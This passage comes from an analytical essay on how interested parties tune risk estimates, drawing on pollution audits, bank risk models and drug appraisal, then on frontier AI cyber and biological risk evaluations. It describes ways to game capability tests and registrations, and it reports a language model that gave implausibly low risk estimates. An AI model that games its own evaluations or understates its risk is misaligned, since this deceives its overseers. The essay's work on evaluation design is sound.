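| What the estimator can still choose | Details of the site, and anything the rules leave open | Which effects count as harm, and part of the safety factor | Whether the evidence is good enough to replace a default |
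| Who can approve a departure | Until 2024 the authorities, on strict conditions; now nobody, for prescribed inputs and software | EFSA itself | EPA, though courts can overrule it |

The Dutch rules leave the least choice, and they are the only ones of the three written mainly for estimators who gain from a low risk estimate. This seems appropriate, since EFSA and the EPA did not profit from the result and could more safely leave themselves more room for judgement, although both have been accused of bias.

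RIVM's *Framework for the adjustment of the quantitative risk assessment methodology* sets out who must take which steps before a new finding changes the Dutch method. A procedure like this can make changes orderly, but someone still has to ask for them. The gas plant's new flame model, the rat kidney tumours and the chloroform threshold all lowered the estimated risk, and companies had an interest in each. People who would gain from a higher estimate, such as residents near a chemical site, rarely have the money to validate a competing model. Unless the regulator looks for evidence that the risk is higher as well as evidence that it is lower, a strict procedure will mostly allow changes that companies can pay to justify.

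## Do prescribed methods hold when the estimator gains from a low number?

A regulator can prescribe how to calculate a risk, but someone still has to supply the inputs. The Dutch manual for chemical sites provides many of them. Elsewhere, the regulated company often supplies them or pays someone else to, and both the company and whoever it pays have a reason to prefer a low figure. Researchers have measured the consequences in factory pollution, bank lending, assessments of criminal offenders and drug prices.

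### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In Gujarat, a state in western India, plants with a high potential to pollute must submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit three times, follow standard sampling procedures and report the results in a fixed format to the plant and the state regulator. But the plant chooses and pays the auditor. The court that created the scheme in 1996 expected problems and added safeguards. Audit teams must have technical degrees and be recertified every two years, no firm may audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify auditors who file false reports.

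In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had independent engineering colleges repeat some of the third-party auditors' pollution readings without warning. The limit for dust and soot from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, and only 7 per cent above it. The colleges found 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent above the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

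Readings can bunch just under a limit without cheating. A plant that pays for every reduction may cut emissions only until it meets the limit, or the regulator may have set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet. In either case the true emissions would also bunch under the limit, but the colleges' readings showed that they did not.

Little of the gap can be due to plants cleaning up for the audit, even though they knew the date in advance and the colleges came unannounced. Duflo and colleagues also tested a reformed scheme in which plants still knew the date, and there the auditors reported far more violations.

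The low fees suggest a simpler explanation, that auditors probably never took some of the readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Auditors even reported some very clean plants as only just within the limit, presumably because making up a passing reading was cheaper than taking a real one. Making up readings is cruder than the tuning in the invented risk model, where the analyst started from real data.

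The trial of the reform covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, a randomly chosen half had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to pay for real measurements, and knew that the colleges would repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

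False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, but auditors still placed 39 per cent of plants under the new scheme just below the dust limit, while the colleges found only 14 per cent there. Audit firms that worked under both schemes reported more violations under the new one, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

The reformed plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of this difference, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Accurate numbers changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power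 over 70 per cent of the time when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but less than 10 per cent of the time when a plant was less than 50 per cent over.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The prescribed measurements were the same under both schemes, so the improvement came from changing who picked the auditors, how they earned their fees and whether anyone checked their work. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. They also warn that over a longer period the people doing the checks might start colluding with the auditors.

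### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank can get a low risk estimate without inventing data, because its models leave room for judgement. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, to absorb losses. Riskier loans require more capital. Since 2007, an international agreement called Basel II has let banks apply to calculate the requirement with their own models. The regulator fixes the formula and the bank supplies the inputs, above all the probability that each borrower will default within a year. Supervisors have to approve each model, and the bank can't change it afterwards without permission.

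*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies 45 large banks in Germany that moved their loans to model-based regulation one portfolio at a time. A company could therefore have loans from two of these banks when only one bank had moved its loan. Both banks estimated the company's probability of default, but the estimate affected the capital requirement only at the bank that had moved its loan. For the same company in the same year, estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that did not.

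They were also too low compared with what happened next. The table covers loans under the new system.

| Bank's estimate of the probability of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the estimate | Capital needed per €100 of unsecured loan, using the estimate | Same, using the actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
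| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The error was largest for the borrowers that banks rated safest, where a slightly lower estimate reduces required capital the most under the regulator's formula. If the calculation had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76 per cent more than the rules required.

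The banks apparently knew about risks they did not report, rather than just being unlucky that the financial crisis fell within this period. They charged higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, even to the same company in the same year.

Supervisors had approved the models, and Behn and colleagues found no sign that banks cut their estimates for existing loans when they changed systems. The underestimation was worse for loans issued after the reform. It most likely came through the more subjective inputs. A model might include a loan officer's opinion of a company's management, for example, and the officer could leave out bad news. The link between required capital and actual losses was also weaker at banks that used the advanced version of the system, where they estimated more of the formula's inputs themselves. Behn and colleagues think the banks made the most of the discretion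 they had, and do not call any of this fraud.

Banks that are short of capital have the most to gain from a low risk estimate. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) used American records of large loans that several banks share, where each bank reports its own estimate for the same borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default. The difference between a weakly and a strongly capitalised bank could be as large as one percentage point, when the average estimate was about 2.5 per cent.

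The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, and it was concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know little. Both findings count against the innocent explanation that bolder banks hold less capital and also see less danger. The incentive is a slightly less certain explanation, though, because some banks in the sample were still trying out their models and did not yet save any capital by reporting low numbers.

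### Backtesting and the output floor

It can take years to find out whether a bank has underestimated loan defaults, but a bank knows every day how much its traders have lost. Regulators use these losses for backtesting, which means comparing past estimates with what then happened. A bank estimates its value-at-risk, the trading loss it should exceed on only one day in 100. In the years that researchers have studied, its capital requirement for trading was

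required capital = value-at-risk over ten days × multiplier

The multiplier was 3 if losses had exceeded the daily estimate four times or fewer in the past year. Each additional loss above the estimate raised it, up to 4 at the tenth.

In an invented example, a bank's honest estimate is $100 million, so it needs $300 million of capital. If it reports $70 million instead, it needs only $210 million. Assuming that its gains and losses follow a bell curve, its losses will exceed the lower estimate about 13 times a year instead of two or three, and the multiplier will rise from 3 to 4. The bank will then need $280 million, which is still less than the honest estimate requires. The extra scrutiny from supervisors is probably a stronger deterrent than the higher multiplier.

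*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) covers 16 large banks in North America and Europe from 2002 to 2013. A bank's losses should exceed its value-at-risk estimate on one day in 100, or about 0.63 times per quarter. The actual average was close to this, at 0.54, but it was 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 during it. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its estimate 1.17 more times in the next quarter. Extra risk-taking would not produce this pattern, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher value-at-risk, and its losses should still exceed that estimate on one day in 100.

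A bank with a poor model might have lost capital and underestimated its losses in the same crisis, without any intention to mislead. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks just below and just above the point where the multiplier starts to rise. Banks above that point already face closer scrutiny, so they have less to lose from another low estimate. In the following quarter, their losses exceeded their estimates almost five times as often as those of the banks just below. This fits deliberate underreporting, but a bank whose losses have exceeded its estimates five times instead of four may also have a slightly worse model, and 16 banks can't provide many such cases.

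Penalties from backtesting also come late, if at all. A bank short of capital gets immediate relief from underreporting its risk, and by the time it is penalised it may be able to raise money more cheaply. Begley and colleagues found that underreporting was worst when the whole financial system was under stress and regulators most needed accurate numbers.

The Basel Committee, the group of supervisors that writes the international standards, agreed on a blunter remedy in 2017. A bank's capital requirement is a percentage of its total assets, with each asset weighted by its risk. Under the output floor, a bank that calculates this total with its own models must use a figure of at least 72.5 per cent of the total from the regulator's standard method. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At 8 per cent, it then needs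 €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion.

The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate, but it does not make the estimate more accurate, and it penalises a bank whose loans really are unusually safe. A bank can also still understate its total as far as the floor, so one whose accurate total is €90 billion could report €72.5 billion.

Governments disagree about whether to adopt the floor. European Union rules phase it in from 50 per cent in 2025 to the full 72.5 per cent in 2030. In the United States, regulators issued three new proposals in March 2026 and withdrew their 2023 plan, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, point out that the new plan has no deadline. Wilkes (2026), in *Europe’s next chore*, reports that the United States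 has rejected the output floor and that this leaves the EU with difficult decisions. European banks can now lobby against the floor, which was meant to stop banks from tuning their estimates, by arguing that it puts them at a disadvantage.

### Experts who know which side hired them

Knowing who is paying can influence an expert even when there is no capital requirement to meet. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) demonstrated this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from their case files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. In real trials, lawyers can look for experts who already lean their way, but the researchers assigned the sides at random, so any consistent difference between the two groups had to come from the experts'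 beliefs about who had hired them.

The experts used two standard instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised requires judgements about traits such as superficial charm and lack of remorse. The Static-99R, which estimates how likely a sex offender is to reoffend, relies mostly on facts such as the offender's age and previous convictions. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. On the psychopathy checklist, the gap was as large as 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert then gave a higher score than about 80 per cent of the defence experts.

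The gap was smaller on the Static-99R. The obvious reason is that it uses facts such as the number of past convictions, which are hard to skew, though the two instruments also measure different things, which may also explain part of the difference. Both instruments have scoring rules, but the rules for judging remorse did not stop experts from leaning towards the side they thought was paying them.

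### Drug prices and the NICE reference case

Health services often decide whether to pay for a new drug by comparing its cost with its benefit, usually measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in perfect health. If a drug costs £20,000 more than the existing treatment and gives the average patient one more QALY, it costs £20,000 per QALY. The payer sets an acceptance threshold for this figure, and the drug's manufacturer often funds the calculation.

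In *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, Xie and Zhou (2022) compared 8,192 published cost-effectiveness analyses, of which companies had funded 2,437. The odds of a result below $50,000 per QALY were about twice as high for company-funded studies as for the rest, and the odds of a result below $150,000 were more than three times as high. Among treatments that cost more and worked better than the alternative, the cost per QALY was 33 per cent lower in company-funded studies.

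Some of this difference may be real. A company can choose to study its best products, and it can cut a drug's price until the drug meets the threshold, which benefits the payer. Companies may also leave unfavourable calculations unpublished. Comparing published studies can't separate these explanations from biased modelling, so the 33 per cent can't be attributed to tuning alone.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the health service should fund. For many years it normally accepted drugs that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), and in December 2025 the government announced an increase to between £25,000 and £35,000. Companies submit their own calculations, but since 2004 NICE has prescribed much of the method in its "reference case", which specifies whose costs count, how to measure quality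 of life and how much to discount future benefits.

The discount rate shows how much a single fixed choice can matter. NICE normally requires 3.5 per cent a year, so a QALY gained in 30 years counts as 1 ÷ 1.035³⁰, or 0.36 of a QALY today. At 1.5 per cent it would count as 0.64. A company free to choose the lower rate could make a treatment with distant benefits look almost twice as good without changing any of the medical evidence.

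The reference case can't specify what will happen to patients after a trial ends. If a cancer trial lasts three years, someone has to estimate how many patients will be alive after ten, and several curves may fit the trial data equally well. American regulators face the same difficulty when they use rat studies to estimate risks at low doses. NICE therefore has an independent academic group examine the company's model and test other assumptions, and a committee decides which assumptions to accept. Companies can submit analyses that depart from the reference case, but they have to justify the departures and include the standard analysis too.

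### What independence and checking add

A fixed method narrows the range of an estimate where it replaces a judgement with a fact or a set value. This probably explains the smaller gap on the Static-99R, and NICE does the same by setting the discount rate. But in Gujarat, the measurements left auditors almost nothing to judge, and they made up the results. Only a second reading could expose this. Someone the plant had not hired had to take it, and the auditor had to lose something if it showed that the first reading was false.

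Checks are also weaker when companies choose who checks them. Duflo and colleagues argue that repeat readings alone would give auditors little reason to be honest, because an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still win more business. Laws that require independent audits of AI developers will have the same problem if the developers pick and pay the auditors.

In Gujarat and at the banks, the checks worked because people could compare the reported numbers with measurements of the smoke in the chimney, the day's trading losses or the share of borrowers who failed to repay. Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, so a checker can only review the inputs and the reasoning. That is much easier if the company had to commit to some of them before it knew what estimate they would produce.

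## Which parts of a frontier AI risk estimate could be fixed in advance?

A company could commit to most of a risk estimate before it tests a new AI system, provided someone has already written down the method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps: choose scenarios, build a risk model for each, estimate the risk without AI, choose the tests that count as evidence, translate test results into values for the model, and combine the values. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied these steps to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they explain their choices in enough detail to show where someone could tune an estimate and what a registration would have to contain to prevent that.

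### Scenarios and formulas

A scenario in the cyber model combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The methodology's categories allow 560 combinations, which Murray and colleagues cut to nine with help from four cybersecurity experts. They favoured attacks that were already common, dropped unrealistic ones and duplicates, and kept only those where they expected AI to help noticeably. These are sensible rules, but a company could use the last one to leave out an awkward scenario, which would then stay out whatever later tests showed. A registration can list the scenarios and give a reason for each one left out.

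The company also has to fix in advance how much of the acceptance limit each scenario may use up. Suppose the limit for all cyber damage that a system adds is $500 million a year. One scenario's share of the limit would be $50 million if the company decides that it represents a tenth of that damage, and $100 million if it decides on a fifth. The methodology includes this conversion but has no rule for choosing the fraction.

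For each scenario, the model multiplies attempts, chance of success and damage per success, as the invented model for lethal attacks did, but it splits attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attacks each makes in a year. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step of the attack. Murray and colleagues took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, and left out any tactic whose failure would not stop the attack. Every step that could fail lowers the estimate, so adding one that attackers complete 80 per cent of the time cuts it by a fifth.

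The analyst must also decide how the attacker's methods combine. Suppose experts think each of two methods works 30 per cent of the time. If the attacker needs both, the chance of success is 9 per cent. If the attacker has to pick one, it is 30 per cent, and if the attacker can try both independently, it is 51 per cent. The cyber model allows all three arrangements, so the same expert judgements can give results that differ more than fivefold.

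A company can register all of this in full, ideally as the code that will do the calculation. Outsiders could then see what is missing. For instance, the cyber model makes no allowance for routes to success that nobody has listed. The methodology acknowledges that such an allowance matters but omits it for simplicity, which lowers the estimates.

### The baseline and the test

The third step is to estimate the risk without AI. Murray and colleagues used incident reports, law enforcement data and case studies, and had an expert review each scenario. In a small test of such reviews, described in the methodology, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and a planted error may be easier to spot than a number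 that someone has shaded by a few per cent. Murray and colleagues also worry that reviewers who are shown a finished model will stay close to its numbers.

A company can register its baseline figures and their sources, but it should also register how it will use them in the calculation. Suppose experts say that, with AI, attacks would cause $60 million of damage a year. Raising the baseline from $20 million to $30 million cuts the added damage from $40 million to $30 million. If the experts say instead that AI would triple the damage, the same change raises the added damage from $40 million to $60 million.

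The fourth step is to choose risk indicators, the measurable quantities that serve as evidence for values in the model. Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and chose two that the best systems could not yet complete. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from schemes that pay people to find them. When they ran their simulations in October 2025, the best system solved a little over half of Cybench. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93 per cent and rejected the benchmark as too easy. A registration that named Cybench would have gone out of date in less than a year, so it would have needed a rule for replacing the benchmark.

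Even a good benchmark's results depend on capability elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a system's best performance. Anterola and colleagues prefer a test in which the AI must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Results improved by up to 59 per cent when systems could use 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text a model processes) instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts in one evaluation and six of ten in a later one. If a risk model took its chance of success straight from this test, the estimate would have doubled.

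Anterola and colleagues would therefore fix the token budget, the software around the model and the number of attempts in advance. Under their proposed rule, a company must add safeguards if the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero. With the type of interval they specify, the lower end rises above zero as soon as the system completes the attack once, so one lucky run can still decide the outcome, which the rule was meant to prevent. The chance of triggering the rule therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A system that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 92 per cent chance in 50. If a company could choose the number during testing, it could avoid the safeguard requirement by stopping before the first success.

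### Stating the risk for every possible score

Advance commitment would help most at the fifth step. Nobody can observe how much an unreleased system helps criminals, so Murray and colleagues used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities and other estimates from experts. They chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they asked experts to estimate a quantity in the model, assuming that the task was the hardest one the AI available to attackers could solve.

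The question doesn't mention any particular system, so experts can answer it before a company tests or even trains its new system. Their answers form a table that maps test scores to risk. The company then runs the test, finds the row for its score and reads off the estimate. The invented table below covers ransomware attacks on small firms, with attackers and attacks per attacker merged into one column.

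| Hardest level the system solves | Attacks per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Total damage per year | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 5% | $200,000 | $20m | – |
| 1 | 2,000 | 6% | $200,000 | $24m | $4m |
| 2 | 2,750 | 6% | $200,000 | $33m | $13m |
| 3 | 3,500 | 8% | $200,000 | $56m | $36m |
| 4 | 6,000 | 10% | $250,000 | $150m | $130m |
| 5 | 10,000 | 15% | $300,000 | $450m | $430m |

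If the limit is $50 million of added damage, everyone knows before the test that a system at level 3 passes and a system at level 4 fails. The analyst who brought 20 expected deaths down to 9.6 did it by revising inputs after seeing the total. A registered table leaves no inputs to revise at that point. Outsiders can also criticise the level 4 row before any release depends on it.

This works only if the experts finish early enough. AI companies test their systems throughout development, so a company may already suspect that its next system will reach level 4 and want a low estimate in that row. It should either register the table before it has those test results or have no say in who the experts are. Sharing one table among several companies would also help, as the single manual did for Dutch chemical sites, because nobody could tailor it to one product.

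The plan also has to define what it means to solve a task. In the methodology, experts are told to assume that the AI succeeds more than nine times out of ten, but Murray and colleagues describe the score as the hardest task that the AI completes in a single attempt. A system that solves a task half the time would often pass the single-attempt test but fall far short of the success rate the experts assumed. Real systems also fail some easy tasks and solve harder ones, so a single "hardest level" is an approximation, and someone has to decide how to choose it.

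### How far the published work goes

Murray and colleagues consulted human experts on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. Each had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of difficulty, discuss the answers with the others and then estimate everything again. Such a process takes weeks or months of part-time work.

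Some of the answers were odd. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it. Another gave the same figure for every task, regardless of difficulty. An analyst could make a decent case for discarding either answer, but one who has seen the total knows which exclusions would lower it. The plan should specify which answers the analysts will query or exclude.

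For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five imaginary experts. They compared the model with the human panel on the ransomware scenario. Its probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. If three quantities are each 70 per cent too low, their product is 97 per cent too low. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's. A company that saw both estimates before choosing one could therefore greatly lower its reported risk through that choice alone.

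The language model also sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder task. In two of the nine scenarios, it rated attackers with the best current AI as less dangerous than attackers without it. The reason given in its output was that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues suspect that the model's ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which pulled the averages down. If a company registered a table in which a harder task had a lower risk, it could lower its risk estimate by building a more capable system. A plan could require an explanation for any row with a lower risk than the row before it.

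The last step combines the answers by simulation. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. This produces a distribution of possible risks, so someone has to decide which point in it to compare with the limit. The human experts' results for ransomware were so skewed that the mean was above the 75th percentile.

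Suppose nine experts estimate the added damage at 10, 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40 and 450 million dollars. The median is $20 million and the mean is $70 million, so if the limit is $50 million, the system passes on the median and fails on the mean. The mean is the right figure for a limit on expected damage, but here a single expert raises it from $22.5 million to $70 million. Neither a formula nor registration can establish whether that expert is confused or is the only one to have noticed the danger, but registration stops the company from choosing how to combine the estimates after it has seen them.

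### A conditional forecast that came due early

The Forecasting Research Institute ran something close to a test of this approach in 2025. It asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, along with 22 forecasters with strong records, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts did not expect this until after 2030. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that had helped to create the test, then found that OpenAI's o3 model already seemed to match such a team in April 2025.

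The experts had therefore stated what the result would mean before they knew it. The result implied a fivefold increase in risk, to 1.5 per cent, and nobody could say that they had picked that figure to suit o3. The experts had also said that safeguards on AI models, combined with mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, would bring the risk back down to 0.4 per cent.

It is less clear that 1.5 per cent was the right estimate for o3. Experts who think a capability is at least five years away may imagine a system that is also much better at everything else. A system that passes the test early could be good at answering virology questions without having those other abilities. The methodology contributes to this problem by encouraging experts to infer an AI's broader abilities from the hardest task it can solve. Experts might reasonably want to revise a conditional estimate once they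 see that the actual system differs from the one they imagined. But a company would also give this reason for rejecting an unwelcome result, so a plan should define the condition with several tests instead of one.

The study came with no limit on acceptable risk, and nobody had to act on its results. In May 2025, according to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic provisionally declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI later treated GPT-5 as having reached its equivalent threshold, and both companies described this as a precaution. Their thresholds concern what a system can do, so neither company gave a formal role to the fivefold increase the experts estimated.

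### Registering the experiments

The table converts test results into risk, but someone could still tune the tests. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a registration template for studies that use AI systems as experimental subjects. Researchers state the exact version of each model, the full wording of every prompt, the settings that control randomness, the compute limits, and the rules for retries and refusals. If they plan to try several models or prompts, they list them all in advance and report every result.

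Researchers who fill in the template also report how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests and whether the results shaped the plan. This matters more for AI than for medicine because an AI company can rerun a test overnight, whereas a drug company can't run a large trial 15 times and register the version that worked. Other researchers have argued that pre-registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to try many versions without disclosing them. People can still lie about their pilots, but they would have to do so in a dated document that test logs might contradict.

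Some choices depend on early results, and Vaccaro allows for staged plans. For example, researchers may commit to using harder tasks if a pilot shows accuracy above 90 per cent. A company could use a similar rule to replace a benchmark that has become too easy.

To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro ran a simulation on anchoring, the tendency to give an estimate close to a number just seen. It combined nine language models, three styles of instruction, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions of one experiment. On the index used, zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from strongly negative, meaning the models moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies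 and reported that AI systems consistently anchor as people do, or that they don't.

The range somewhat exaggerates the problem. It treats each question as a separate version of the experiment, whereas most researchers would average over all five. The most extreme of 2,430 results will also partly reflect chance. The simulation didn't directly concern risk estimates, but anyone who uses a language model in place of experts has to choose a model, a prompt and a set of imaginary people, and can rerun the whole panel in minutes.

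Vaccaro is too optimistic about the record of pre-registration. The comparison of 193 pairs of psychology studies did not find that registered studies report smaller effects or more null results, but the paper cites it as evidence of both.

Companies also use uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers should pre-register these trials because the results can affect whether a company releases a system. They want national AI safety institutes to run a secure registry, where independent reviewers would examine each plan before the trial. Only approved people could read the plan, because its details might help an attacker, a problem that most medical trials don't have. They also argue that researchers should claim AI makes no difference only if a test shows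 that any effect lies within limits set in advance. Drug regulators require much the same when a company claims that its new drug is no worse than an old one.

At least one large trial has been pre-registered. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices a series of virology-related laboratory tasks. Of those who could use AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet (four people against five). An analysis devised afterwards pooled the tasks and suggested that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A company would rather quote the completion rates and its critics the 1.4, but because of the registration, readers know that completion was the planned measure. Nine successes are too few to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

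A threshold fixed in advance does little good if the plan doesn't say how to treat uncertainty. Anthropic has compared results from its uplift trials with a threshold of 2, which Anterola and colleagues describe as pre-registered. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97. The samples were small, and the figures came without confidence intervals. Under the drug regulators' rule, the whole interval would have to lie below 2, so a result of 1.97 could hardly pass.

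The type of task also matters. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people on biology tasks done on a computer and concluded that AI can let people with limited training match or outperform experts. Someone who waited for the results could cite the laboratory trial as evidence of low risk or the computer study as evidence of high risk.

Uplift trials could also test whether a table that converts scores to risk is accurate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes registering its predictions of how much AI will help people in cyber trials, then comparing them with the results. This comparison is the only part of the six steps that would reveal experts' errors before an actual attack did.

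### Assumptions that registration can't improve

A company can register a value in advance even if it is a guess. Anterola and colleagues calculate that public access to a system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to global cyber damage. They divide existing cybercrime into ten types of attack, each with its own frequency, chance of success and damage. But they chose these values to add up to their $500 billion starting figure, so the division provides no further evidence. In their model, about 73 per cent of the extra damage comes from low-skill attacks such as phishing, and they say this share is also a modelling choice.

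They also assume that defenders gain nothing from AI. If defenders could cancel three-quarters of the increase in low-skill attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, still far above their $1 billion benchmark, so their conclusion about public access doesn't depend on this assumption.

Restricted access is a closer call. To stay below the benchmark, a company that serves only vetted customers would have to cut attackers' access to about 1.5 per cent of its level under a public release. Anterola and colleagues multiply the damage by a factor for each kind of release, but they have no source for these factors. Better factors would require measuring how often the wrong people pass identity checks, get around a model's refusals or take over a customer's account. Registering the current factors would stop a company from changing them, but it would also make them seem better supported than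 they are, as happened with the Dutch failure rates for pressure vessels.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues decline to give a numerical risk estimate. There have been almost no sophisticated attacks in modern times, so their frequency, chance of success and harm are all hypothetical. Existing tests mostly cover the stages of an attack that require information, and AI already scores close to the maximum on some of these tests. They provide much less evidence about the stages that require materials and practical skill, which are the main obstacles. No standard test covers the whole process.

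They can specify the form of a future rule. Experts would estimate how much AI improves the chance of success at each stage, and a simulation would combine the estimates. The rule would apply if the improvement exceeded a fixed ratio at the 90th percentile of the simulated results and came from the stages that currently hold attackers back. A panel can always produce a figure, and the Forecasting Research Institute has obtained numbers from biology experts. The obstacle is that no record of past attacks exists to show whether such a figure is too low.

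### A specimen registration

The registration below is for the invented ransomware scenario. A company could file the scenario, formula and expert table first, then add the version of the system once training is finished.

| Item | What the company registers |
|---|---|
| System | The exact version, tested with its safeguards switched off |
| Scenario | Ransomware attacks by small criminal groups on small firms over 12 months, standing for a tenth of all added cyber damage |
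| Formula | Attacks per year × chance of success × damage per success, minus the $20m baseline, supplied as code |
| Test | Five levels with five tasks each, 10 attempts per task, 100 million tokens per attempt and a named set of tools |
| Score | The highest level at which the system solves at least four tasks nine times out of ten, even if it fails at a lower level |
| Pilot tests | Every earlier run of this system, or a close relative, on these or similar tasks |
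| Expert panel | Nine people chosen by the regulator, who finish before the company has any pilot results |
| Table | The experts' values for every level, each marked as measured, estimated by experts or assumed |
| Aggregation | Equal weight for each expert; the mean decides, and the company also reports the median and the mean without each expert in turn |
| Restricted access | No reduction unless an outside auditor has measured how many attackers get through |
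| Limit | $50m of added damage per year |
| Deviations | The company reports the estimate with and without each change |
| Timestamp | A hash of all the files, lodged with an outside registry before the first test that counts |

If the system solves the level 4 tasks reliably but the level 5 tasks only six times out of ten, it scores 4. The estimate is then $130 million, and the company may not release the system under this plan. Without the entry on restricted access, the company could announce that it will serve only vetted customers and multiply the estimate by a factor of its choice. Any factor below 0.38 would bring the estimate under the limit.

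A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing a single comma in the file produces a different hash. A company can therefore publish the hash of its plan straight away, keep the sensitive parts confidential and later prove to an auditor that it hasn't altered them. Manchuliantsau (2026), in *From Checker to Forecaster*, used a hash in a small study that scored start-up companies by their prospects, freezing the scores and recording the file's hash before adding data on how the companies had fared. The companies dated from 2012 to 2014, so their fates were already public. The hash could show that nobody had edited the scores, but not that whoever produced them didn't know the outcomes.

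With hashes, a company could also lodge ten plans, each with a different table, wait for the test result and reveal only the plan that gives the lowest estimate. To prevent this, the registry would have to accept only one plan per system and keep a public list of every plan that a company has lodged or withdrawn.

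## Could the people who estimate AI risk be kept blind?

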